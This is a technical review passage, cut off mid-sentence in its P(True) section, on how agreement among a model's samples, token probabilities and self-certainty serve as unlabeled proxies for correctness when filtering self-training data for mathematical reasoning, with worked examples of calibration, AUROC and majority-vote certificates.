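# Self-consistency and confidence as proxies for correctness of a model's own reasoning

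## Choosing training examples without an answer key

Self-training tries to improve a language model by training it on text that it wrote itself. In mathematics, the model attempts many problems, a filter keeps some of the attempts, and further training (fine-tuning) makes the model more likely to write solutions like the ones kept. With an answer key, the filter is a simple program that checks each final answer against the key. Without a key, the filter has to use how often the model's attempts reach the same answer, the probability the model assigns to an answer, or the confidence it states. These are all proxies for correctness, and any of them can be high when the answer is wrong.

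Choosing training examples without an answer key is hardest when the model is more capable than its source of labels. For example, a large model (the strong student) may have learned from the solutions of a smaller, less reliable model (the weak teacher). If the student can solve problems that the teacher can't, the teacher can't check those solutions. A researcher who wants to train the student further on its own solutions then has to decide which ones to trust.

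### Weak teachers and strong students

This arrangement comes from OpenAI, where Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels. This is the weak teacher, and its predictions on fresh examples are the weak labels.
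2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with good supervision.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the student between the other two:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (strong ceiling − teacher's score)

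If the teacher solves 40% of the test problems, the ceiling model 80% and the student 60%, PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones, 0 means the student only matched its teacher, and a negative value means it did worse. Calculating PGR requires true answers, so the experimenters have an answer key even though the student never trains on it.

Burns and colleagues tested the procedure with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modeling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot replies a person will prefer. Students beat their teachers almost everywhere, but the margins varied widely. On the language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess, the PGR was near zero with the smallest teachers and could pass 40% when teacher and student were close in size. On reward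 modeling, it was usually around 10%. An auxiliary loss that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions helped a good deal on the language tasks. The intuition is that a large pretrained model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and weak labels only need to bring it out.

Those tasks call for a label or a single chess move, but in mathematics a weak label is a whole written solution. Yang, Ma and Liu extended the setup to this case in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024). They split a training set in half. A small model such as Llama2-7b learned from the half with solutions, while the strong student, Llama2-70b, got only the questions from the other half. One of those questions, paraphrased, asks how many roommates John has if Bob has 10 and John has five more than twice as many. The weak teacher left out the doubling and answered 10 + 5 = 15 instead of 25.

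Fine-tuning a student on everything its teacher writes can leave it less accurate than the teacher. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a student trained this way on solutions from the small model Gemma-2b reached 10.0% accuracy, while Gemma-2b itself reached 11.6%. Yang and colleagues therefore used the student to help select the solutions. They first kept those on which both models reached the same answer, and later trusted the answers that appeared most often in the student's own samples.

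### Right answers and right solutions

A language model writes a solution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Ten runs on the same question can therefore produce ten different texts, called samples. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 80% and 20% for two tokens become about 94% and 6%, and close to 0, the software almost always picks the most likely token.

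Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight samples per problem at temperature 0.6. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, used 0.6 for two of their models and 1.0 for the third, following the developers' recommendations. Lowering the temperature makes samples more alike whether or not they are right, so the setting is worth checking in any study of agreement.

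Each sample consists of a reasoning chain (the written steps) and a final answer, usually a number or a short expression. A right answer does not guarantee a sound chain. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives examples. In one, the required answer is m + n, and an invalid method gives the wrong m and n but the right total, because 9 + 20 and 7 + 22 both equal 29. In another, the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and on the next line writes x = 73, which happens to be correct.

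How often a right answer rests on unsound reasoning depends on the problems and on how strict the marker is. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students marked solutions by the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems. An answer was right if it matched the reference, and a solution was sound if every step followed from the problem and the steps before it. The models gave the right answer to 80.1% of the problems and a sound solution to 39.7%, so only about half of the right answers had sound reasoning behind them. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave 13 right answers and no sound solutions. The marking was strict, and spotting a pattern and trusting it counted as an error.

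For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants and finalists in national selection grade more than 5,000 machine-written proofs. Models varied a lot in how often they reached a right answer without a valid proof. Requiring a valid proof as well as a right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Newer models still make false steps in solutions that reach the right answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected physics solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a false step in 24 of the 154 that ended in the right answer. This figure is not directly comparable with those from olympiad mathematics, because the subject is different and the count includes any false claim, even a harmless one.

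Even in grade-school arithmetic, a model can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, ran automatic checks on solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model and rejected about 34% of those with right answers. One rejected solution contains the line 9 × 5 = 50 but still ends with the correct answer, 45. Some of the checking matches strings of text, so 34% is a rough estimate of how often the reasoning was flawed.

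Self-consistency compares only final answers, so it can't distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. This matters for training because fine-tuning teaches the model the chain of reasoning as well as the answer.

### Three signals and six questions

Agreement is the share of a model's sampled solutions to a question that reach the most common final answer. Yang and colleagues call this "confidence"; many other papers call it self-consistency. Answer probability is a score computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of a solution or answer. Verbalized confidence is the certainty the model states in words or as a number. P(True), a related measure, is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct.

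Suppose the student answers six questions ten times each, and someone with the answer key checks whether its most common answer to each question is right.

| Question | Agreement | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | right |
| B | 0.9 | wrong |
| C | 0.8 | right |
| D | 0.7 | right |
| E | 0.5 | wrong |
| F | 0.4 | wrong |

When there is no answer key for training, the most common answer becomes a pseudo-label, which the training treats as correct although nobody has checked it.

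**Calibration** is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The six agreement values average 0.72 and only half of the answers are right, so agreement, read as a probability, is too high here. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin b by its share of the N answers:

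ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

With questions A to D in one bin and E and F in another, the upper bin has mean confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0.75, the lower bin has 0.45 and 0, and the ECE is 4/6 × 0.10 + 2/6 × 0.45 = 0.22. Three bins of two questions each would give 0.38 for the same answers, so an ECE from a small sample may be unreliable. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers. Del and colleagues don't use ECE for agreement, partly because agreement changes in coarse steps (tenths, with ten samples) and a share of samples may not behave like a probability.

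**Discrimination** is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half a win, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) notes, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The six questions give nine pairs of one right and one wrong answer. A scores higher than all three wrong answers, while C and D each score higher than E and F but lower than B. The right answer therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78.

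Scores can have either property without the other. If every score in the table moves halfway towards 1.0, the mean rises to 0.86 while accuracy stays at 0.50, so calibration gets much worse. AUROC is still 7/9 because the order of the questions has not changed. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a model that inflates all its confidences equally. If all six questions instead get a score of 0.5, calibration is perfect because half of the answers are right, but the scores can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.5). *Know When You're Wrong* reports the first pattern in several real models, whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well while their ECE is high.

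Some papers also report the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. *EpiCaR* (2026) points out that the score mixes calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The score is 0.225 for the table and 0.25 for the uninformative constant.

A filter also needs a threshold, which affects its **precision**, the share of kept examples that are correct, and its **coverage**, the share of all examples that it keeps. A threshold of 0.6 keeps A to D, three of which are right, so precision is 0.75 and coverage is 0.67. A stricter threshold can lower precision. Raising it to 0.75 removes D, a right answer, but keeps B, a confident mistake, so precision falls to 0.67. Removing B requires a threshold above 0.9, which leaves only one question.

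Filtering out wrong answers can also discard many correct ones, even when the confidence signal is calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate, which is calibration, from knowing which particular answers are wrong. In its simulation, a well-calibrated score has an AUROC of 0.71, which the paper describes as typical of published results. Using that score to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% discards 52% of the valid answers. The loss falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. The simulation concerns factual questions, but the same calculation applies to any filter with the same score distributions.

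AUROC does not determine precision either, because precision also depends on how hard the questions are. If a harder set has three copies of each wrong case and one of each right case, AUROC stays at 7/9. But the threshold of 0.6 now keeps three right answers and three copies of B, so precision falls from 0.75 to 0.50. A threshold that worked on school problems may therefore let in far more errors on olympiad problems, even if the signal ranks answers just as well.

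Calibration is useful here because the researcher cannot measure precision without a key. If confidence matched accuracy, the mean confidence of the kept examples would be a reasonable estimate of their precision. For examples A to D, the mean confidence is 0.85, but the actual precision is 0.75.

### Choosing an answer, choosing a question

Researchers use confidence scores in two ways. They compare several samples of the same question to choose an answer, and they compare different questions to decide which of the chosen answers to keep. A score can work well for one of these uses and be useless for the other.

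Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, give an example of a score that distinguishes well between questions but not between answers to the same question. A model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and the score assigns 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated, and if the two kinds of question are equally common, its AUROC across all answers is 0.95. But it can't help to choose between answers to the same question, because they all have the same score. It would be excellent as a training filter, because 95% of the answers would be right if only those to easy questions were kept.

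They also found that the best-calibrated confidence score was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones on the same question. Their method weights each sample's vote by a confidence score, and they tested it with nine models on four datasets. The best-calibrated score, a stated yes-or-no judgment, was higher for the right answer in a right-wrong pair 52.2% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. P(True) had a larger calibration error, but its rate was 62.3%. With ten samples per question, weighting by P(True) matched the accuracy that a plain majority vote needed 18.6 samples to reach.

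It is doubtful that such weighting helps current models. Althoubi tested seven weighted votes on eight newer models, four of them set to reason at length, and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations of vote, model and benchmark beat the plain vote after correction for multiple tests, and the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also finds that a plain majority does better at low temperature than weighting samples by their probability. These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Taubenfeld and colleagues, who gained only about 1% in accuracy from P(True) at ten samples. The larger benefit was needing fewer samples.

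A filter for training data mostly decides which questions to keep, since the vote has already given each question one pseudo-label. Some experiments skip this step. In one of Zhang's comparisons, the filter kept every sample that matched the most common answer to its question, however slim the majority, and retained about 80% of all samples. On the six questions above, this rule keeps 43 of the 60 samples, of which 25 (58%) have the right answer. Adding the threshold of 0.6 leaves 34 samples, including the same 25 right ones (74%). The vote alone can't catch the errors on E and F, because the most common answer to each is wrong.

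Each kept question still requires choosing which chains to train on. Agreement can't distinguish between chains that reach the majority answer. For question C, all eight of them have the same score, including any that reached the answer by luck.

Not every filter on agreement aims at correctness. R-Zero, which trains on machine-written questions, keeps those with agreement between 0.3 and 0.8 and discards those above. Of the six questions, it would keep C to F, counting 0.8 as inside the range, and half of their pseudo-labels are wrong. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) found that this filter raised the share of invalid questions in the training data.

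## Agreement among a model's own samples

Majority voting was at first a way to get better answers from a model without training it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model solve each problem 40 times and returned the final answer that came up most often. If a₁, …, aₘ are the final answers of m samples, the vote returns the answer a with the largest count

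Σ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

One of their problems is to find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. When Google's PaLM-540B generated the most likely token at each step, it subtracted 20 from 60, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

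Wang and colleagues hypothesized that voting works because a problem with one right answer usually has several valid routes to it, while different mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Their results fit this hypothesis. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, and 5 or 10 samples were usually enough for most of the gain. They also found that agreement was highly correlated with accuracy, a correlation that training filters rely on, and suggested using low agreement as a warning sign.

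### What the vote estimates

For a given model, question and temperature, each possible answer a has some probability pₐ of coming out of a single run. The vote is an estimate of the answer with the largest pₐ, called the mode. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, work out how fast the estimate improves. If the samples are independent and there is a single most probable answer, then for n samples and k possible answers

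P(vote ≠ mode) ≤ (k − 1) × e^(−nδ²/2)

where δ is the margin, the difference in probability between the two most probable answers. The paper describes this at one point as a guarantee that the vote is "correct", but what it guarantees is a match with the mode. The true answer appears nowhere in the formula. Drawing more samples removes sampling noise and does nothing else.

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 35%, six wrong answers have 10% each and a seventh has 5%. A single sample is wrong about two times in three, but the vote still converges on the right answer. With 100 samples, the chance that any wrong answer ties with or beats the right one is below 0.3%, according to a sharper bound in the same paper that uses the individual probabilities.

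Now suppose the right answer still has 35%, but one wrong answer has 45% and the remaining 20% is scattered. In a vote of ten samples, the right answer gets more votes than that wrong answer about 30% of the time. With 100 samples it does so about 12% of the time, and with 1,000 almost never. Drawing more samples makes the result worse here because the right answer wins only by chance. A single sample is right 35% of the time in both cases, so a researcher can't use single-sample accuracy to determine which case applies.

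### Independence, scattered errors and matching answers

Independence is the easiest premise to satisfy. Each run starts from the same question with fresh random draws, so the samples are independent given the question unless information passes between runs, as when a prompt includes earlier answers. In *From Discovery to Decision*, Li and Li (2026) tested how well this assumption predicts real votes. They took votes in which the right answer had appeared but was not yet leading, and forecast how often it would go on to win. When they estimated the answer probabilities from 2,000 samples, the forecasts for a public collection of samples were off by less than 0.4 percentage points. When they used 16 samples, the highest forecasts were off by 12 to 28 points on three of four pairs of model and task. Estimating from too few samples seems to be a larger problem than dependence, which Li and Li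 leave as an open question.

Samples that are independent in this sense still provide poor independent evidence that an answer is correct. In Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, a majority of jurors is reliable because each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. With many possible answers, the corresponding condition is that the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one. All the samples come from one model, so if that condition fails on a question, it fails for every sample.

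How well voting works depends heavily on whether errors are spread across many different answers. Li and Li prove that merging several wrong answers into one can never help the vote, and they calculate how much it can hurt. If 30% of responses are right, 10% contain no usable answer and the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, a vote of 16 samples is right 7.4% of the time. If that 60% is split evenly among 32 wrong answers, the vote is right 88.7% of the time.

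In practice, a model's errors scatter across different answers on some problems and cluster on the same answers on others. Li and Li examined public samples from Llama-3-70B on the competition problems in MATH. Increasing the number of samples from 16 to 1,024 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 80.0% to 95.2%, but the accuracy of the vote stayed near 60%. On roughly a third of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but gave a wrong one more often. On GSM8K, the gap between the two measures was only 2.4 points at 16 samples. Many of the clustered errors are self-consistent errors, which the model repeats from sample to sample.

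Some clustering comes from the way a question is presented. In a word-sorting task, Li and Li permuted the input independently for each run of Qwen3.5-4B. Single responses were right about as often as before, but the accuracy of the vote rose by 21.1 points. Most likely, the fixed presentation had been triggering the same mistake repeatedly.

Voting also requires a program to decide whether two answers are the same. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is" and restricted the method to problems with a fixed set of answers. Matching that is too strict splits the vote for the right answer. If 25% of samples end in 1/2, 20% in 0.5 and 30% in the wrong answer 2, a program that compares strings will return 2, although 45% of the samples are right. Matching that is too loose can merge different wrong answers into a group large enough to outvote the right one.

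How much the method of matching answers matters depends on the type of answer. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, used exact string matching for mathematics, and chose the easiest part of one dataset partly because its answers are simple to match. For factual questions, they used a small language model to judge whether each of two answers implies the other. Replacing that model with string matching made no significant difference to their results. For longer responses, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, compared learned numerical summaries. They report better average performance than exact-string voting on six short-answer and five long-answer benchmarks.

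### How often an answer passes the filter

A training filter usually asks for more than a win. It may require, for example, that at least 6 of 10 samples give the same answer. If each sample gives a particular answer with probability p, the chance that the answer passes is

Σ C(10, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)^(10−j), summed over j from 6 to 10

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples out of ten. The same calculation for 60 of 100 samples shows what a larger budget changes.

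| Probability of the answer in one sample | Reaches 6 of 10 | Reaches 60 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 63% | 54% |
| 0.45 | 26% | 0.2% |
| 0.40 | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 0.35 | 9% | under 0.1% |

These figures apply to both right and wrong answers. A wrong answer that the model gives 80% of the time passes this filter 97% of the time, and is almost certain to pass with 100 samples. More samples make the filter better at separating answers the model gives more than 60% of the time from those it gives less often, but they don't change how often the model gives a wrong answer.

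The filter can also discard a correct answer that the vote would choose. In the example with scattered errors, the right answer is the clear favorite at 35% but passes only 9% of the time, while the wrong answer at 45% in the other example passes 26% of the time. This happens because the filter depends on the leading answer's share of all the samples rather than its lead over the next answer, which decides the vote.

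When no answer dominates, a small sample also makes agreement look higher than it is. If ten answers are equally likely, ten samples will almost always include at least one repeat, so agreement will be 0.2 or more even though each answer has a probability of 0.1.

Temperature changes the probabilities themselves, but the effect seems modest within the range researchers normally use. Wang and colleagues varied the sampling settings for PaLM-540B and found that voting kept its advantage on GSM8K. Zollo and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with two models and saw little change in how well their confidence scores matched accuracy.

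Neither result shows that a threshold can stay the same when the temperature changes. Wang and colleagues measured the accuracy of the vote, which depends only on the most common answer, and Zollo and colleagues refitted their confidence scale to the new samples each time. If a lower temperature raises a wrong answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.8, its chance of passing the filter rises from 63% to 97%.

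### Stopping when the lead is large enough

Ten samples may be too many for an easy question and too few for a hard one, so several methods decide while sampling whether to continue. The simplest stop when the remaining samples can no longer change the outcome. Li and Li applied this to votes of 16 samples. For example, an answer that is five votes ahead with four samples left has already won. Stopping at such points saved 28–30% of the samples without changing any result, though the winning answer could still be wrong.

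Other rules stop earlier and accept some risk of picking the wrong leader. *BARS* (2026) lists several, including one that stops when the last few answers are all the same and another that stops when the lead over the runner-up is large compared with its estimated random variation. But checking the lead after every sample gives a program many chances to stop on a lucky streak, so a test designed for a single check will be wrong more often than its stated error rate.

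The Martingale Majority Certificate, which Cordero-Encinar and Duncan introduced, allows this repeated checking. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on the current leader, gaining when a new sample supports the leader and losing when it supports the rival. If the leader were no more probable than the rival, the bets would not be favorable, and the chance that the money ever reached 20 units would be at most 1 in 20. A large total is therefore evidence that the leader is more probable than the rival, however often the total is checked. The rule tests the leader in this way against the runner-up and against all remaining answers combined. Sampling stops when both tests succeed, and the chance that the leader is not the mode is then at most a chosen ε.

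The cost depends heavily on the margin. The *Certified Self-Consistency* project page approximates the number of samples as

N ≈ 2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the leader and the runner-up. In the example with the wrong answer at 45% and the right one at 35%, an error rate of 5% requires about 480 samples. After that many, the rule will typically certify the wrong answer, and by its own standard it has made no error.

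When errors are scattered, with the right answer at 35% and the runner-up at 10%, the formula gives about 43 samples. But the basic rule would probably never stop and certify the vote, even though the scattering makes the vote reliable. Its second comparison fails because the other wrong answers have a combined probability of 55%, more than the leader's. A more general version tests several runners-up separately, which leaves less probability in the combined group.

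Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, designed a certificate for such cases. It compares one answer, chosen in advance, with its strongest observed rival. For a fixed bet size λ between 0 and 1, the bettor's money is

(1 + λ)^(votes for the chosen answer) × (1 − λ)^(votes for the rival)

and it has to reach 3/ε, which is 60 for an error rate of 5%. With λ = 0.5, 12 votes to 1 give about 65, which is enough, while 11 to 1 give about 43. The actual method averages over several values of λ.

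A strong rival answer may also not have appeared yet. An answer with probability u stays unseen through t samples with probability (1 − u)ᵗ, so sampling continues until any unseen answer is very likely to be less probable than the chosen one. In a simulation meant to resemble language-model answers, CITE certified the most probable answer within 512 samples in 93.2% of runs. The earlier certificate did so in at most 0.2% of runs, even with 2,048 samples. On olympiad-level science questions, where gpt-oss-20b gave about 250 different answers per problem, CITE certified about twice as many answers as the earlier certificate.

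For pseudo-labels, having to choose the answer in advance is a restriction, because a researcher normally wants to certify whichever answer turns out to be most common. Ota and colleagues say that doing so needs a further statistical correction, and they leave open whether the method would remain as efficient. They also say that the certificate is "logically distinct" from correctness, which needs a separate signal.

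### How well agreement tracks correctness

Only an experiment with an answer key can show whether the most common answer is usually right. Zollo and colleagues ran one with nine reasoning models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All nine answered questions from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the multilingual PolyMath, and six also answered three sets of factual questions, for a total of 36 combinations of model and dataset. For each of 1,000 questions per dataset, they drew one response and then 100 more. The agreement score was the share of the 100 that gave the same answer as the first.

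Across the 36 combinations, agreement had an average AUROC of 0.836 and an ECE of 0.090. It was much better calibrated in mathematics (ECE 0.037) than on factual questions (0.144). A comparison method trained on true labels had an ECE of 0.038 in mathematics, so using labels did not improve calibration there.

The results for the five Qwen3 models show how much the datasets differ. The calibration error in this table is a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

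| Dataset | Accuracy, lowest to highest model | AUROC of agreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81–95% | 0.795 | 0.037 |
| PolyMath | 64–92% | 0.903 | 0.064 |
| SciQ (science) | 41–69% | 0.817 | 0.168 |
| TriviaQA | 22–70% | 0.894 | 0.123 |
| WebQuestions | 21–46% | 0.718 | 0.204 |

On GSM8K, agreement has the lowest calibration error of the five but the second-lowest AUROC. The models get most of these questions right, so high confidence is nearly always justified, but the few mistakes are hard to pick out. On WebQuestions, where the models are usually wrong, agreement is worst on both measures.

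This is good evidence that agreement carries information about correctness, at least for models of this size on fairly easy mathematics. But it probably overstates how well agreement would filter pseudo-labels. The first response to a question is sometimes an unusual answer that few other samples share, and such answers are easy to recognize as doubtful. Majority voting removes these answers before any filter is applied, so the filter has the harder task of telling right majority answers from wrong ones.

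Agreement also falls as difficulty rises on harder mathematics. On 500 problems from MATH, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that the top answer's lead, relative to its random variation, was smaller and more variable on problems the dataset rates as harder. This result doesn't show how often the top answer to a hard problem is wrong despite a large lead.

### Calibrating confidence from pairs of answers

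Drawing 100 samples per question takes a lot of compute. Zollo and colleagues show that two per question are enough to calibrate a less compute-intensive confidence score without an answer key. Their method, Binary Agreement for Self-consistency Calibration (BASC), checks whether the second sample matches the first. If 70% of a model's samples on a question would match its first answer, a second sample matches with probability 0.7. One match or mismatch gives little information about that question, but the average over many questions is informative.

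The method starts from any score that a single response provides, such as the average probability of its tokens. The steps are:

1. Draw two responses to each of several hundred questions, and record the score of the first and whether the second gives the same answer.
2. Group questions with similar scores and calculate the share of matches in each group. If 100 responses have scores near 0.9 and 70 of the second responses match, a score of 0.9 becomes a confidence of 0.7.
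3. Merge neighboring groups wherever a higher score would otherwise get a lower confidence. Statisticians call this isotonic regression.
4. For a new question, draw one response and convert its score.

Applying this conversion to average token probability lowered the ECE from 0.197 to 0.069 across the 36 combinations. AUROC barely changed, from 0.655 to 0.647, because the conversion preserves the order of the scores except where it creates ties. To improve the ranking, Zollo and colleagues trained a small model to predict matches from the language model's internal state. With five responses per training question, AUROC rose to 0.708, still well below the 0.836 obtained by measuring agreement with 100 samples.

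BASC comes with a mathematical guarantee that its confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of calibration questions grows. For correctness, the guarantee covers only one part of the error. Write C for the reported confidence, S for the true rate of agreement and Z for correctness (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). For answers with the same C,

|average Z − C| ≤ |average S − C| + |average Z − average S|

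The first term on the right shrinks with more data. The second is the gap between agreement and correctness, and adding unlabeled questions does not reduce it. If a model gives wrong answers consistently, BASC will learn to report high confidence in them.

The guarantee also requires that new questions resemble the ones used for calibration. When Zollo and colleagues calibrated token probability on one of the two mathematics datasets and tested it on the other, its average ECE was 0.140, worse than the uncalibrated score's 0.101. The version with the trained predictor had an average ECE of 0.095, slightly better than the uncalibrated score.

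## Answer probability and self-evaluation scores

Measuring agreement takes many samples, but a single solution also gives some evidence of the model's confidence, because the model calculates a probability for every token it writes. A researcher can combine these probabilities into a score with almost no extra computation, or ask the model afterwards whether its solution is right.

Papers call all of these scores "confidence", but they measure different things. Token probabilities mostly show how predictable the wording is. The probability of the final answer shows how likely the model is to give that answer after its reasoning. Only the follow-up score comes from asking the model to judge whether the answer is correct.

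### Total, average and final-answer probability

Suppose a solution has n tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after the question and all the earlier tokens. The total log-probability is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

The sum of the log probabilities of a text's n tokens is the logarithm of the probability of producing exactly that text. Dividing the sum by n gives the length-normalized average. Many papers report either e raised to the power of this average, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or perplexity, which is 1 divided by that mean. The final-answer probability uses only the answer's tokens, given the reasoning before them.

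In the roommates problem from earlier, Bob has 10 roommates and John has five more than twice as many. The table below splits a wrong solution and a right one into pieces and gives each piece a made-up probability. For simplicity, each piece counts as one token.

| Wrong solution | Probability | Right solution | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| John has | 0.90 | John has | 0.90 |
| 10 + 5 | 0.40 | twice 10 | 0.50 |
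| = 15. | 0.98 | = 20, | 0.98 |
| The answer is | 0.95 | and five more: | 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.99 | 20 + 5 | 0.90 |
| | | = 25. | 0.98 |
| | | The answer is | 0.95 |
| | | 25 | 0.99 |

The three scores rank these solutions differently:

| Score | Wrong solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −1.10 | −1.23 |
| Average, as a probability per token | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Final-answer probability | 0.99 | 0.99 |

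The total probability is higher for the wrong solution, even though the model was more likely to begin the right calculation. Every extra token multiplies the probability of the text by a number below 1, so a solution with more steps written out gets a lower total.

Averaging removes this penalty but lets padding raise the score. If the wrong solution first restated the question in four pieces with a probability of 0.99 each, its average would rise from 0.80 to 0.88 and overtake the right solution, with no change in the reasoning. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) reports a similar problem in real output from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Longer responses tended to have better perplexity, and so did responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself.

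The final-answer probability is 0.99 in both cases because the model has already written the result before "The answer is", and the last token only copies it. The model's uncertainty was about whether to double the 10, and it appears several tokens earlier. Some models may determine their answer before they write it down. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which cutting the reasoning short and forcing an immediate answer often left the answer unchanged.

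### Self-certainty

The scores above use only the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty, which uses the probabilities of all the tokens it could have written:

self-certainty = −(1 / nV) × Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V × pᵢⱼ)

Here V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and pᵢⱼ is the probability of vocabulary item j at step i. The score is 0 if every token is equally probable at every step, and it generally rises as probability concentrates on fewer tokens.

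The inner sum weights every vocabulary item equally, so the many improbable tokens largely determine the result. In a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is 2.08 if one token has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. It rises to 3.57 if two tokens have 49.99% each and the others 0.01% each. Self-certainty therefore depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely continuations, and it can be high even when two plausible steps are about equally probable.

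Kang and colleagues tested it for choosing one of 64 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each method chose a correct answer.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 82.08 | 49.09 |
| Best perplexity | 87.81 | 51.96 |
| Highest self-certainty | 88.90 | 56.70 |
| Majority vote | 90.99 | 63.40 |
| Majority vote combined with self-certainty | 90.95 | 64.10 |

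Self-certainty does better than perplexity, but on MATH it falls well short of a plain vote. Perplexity got worse with more samples, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a fluent response that is wrong or has no answer. Perplexity reached 53.34% on MATH with eight responses.

The combined method in the last row is a form of Borda voting, in which a response's rank determines how many votes its answer gets. With N responses ranked by self-certainty, the response at rank r gives its answer (N − r + 1)ᵖ votes, where p controls how much rank matters. In one example, the question is how much 16 glasses cost when every second glass is discounted, and the right answer is $64. Of six responses, the most certain gives 12.5, the next two give 64 and the last three give 50. A plain vote therefore produces 50, and taking the most certain response produces 12.5. Borda voting with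 p = 1 produces 64, which gets 5 + 4 = 9 votes, while the two wrong answers get 6 each.

Across whole datasets, the gain over a plain vote was less than one percentage point. Kang and colleagues also recommend tuning p on problems from the same task, which requires an answer key that researchers using self-training don't have.

Average self-certainty fell as MATH problems got harder, for both correct and incorrect responses. A filter based on self-certainty would therefore tend to keep easier questions, which could raise precision even if the filter detected no errors. Fine-tuning can also raise self-certainty without making the model more accurate, because training on an already probable token usually increases the score even if the token is wrong.

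### P(True)

P(True) comes from Anthropic, where Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then judge it. The model reads the question and the proposed answer, followed by a prompt asking whether the answer is true or false. The score comes from the probabilities of the next token, before the model writes anything. A common way to calculate it is

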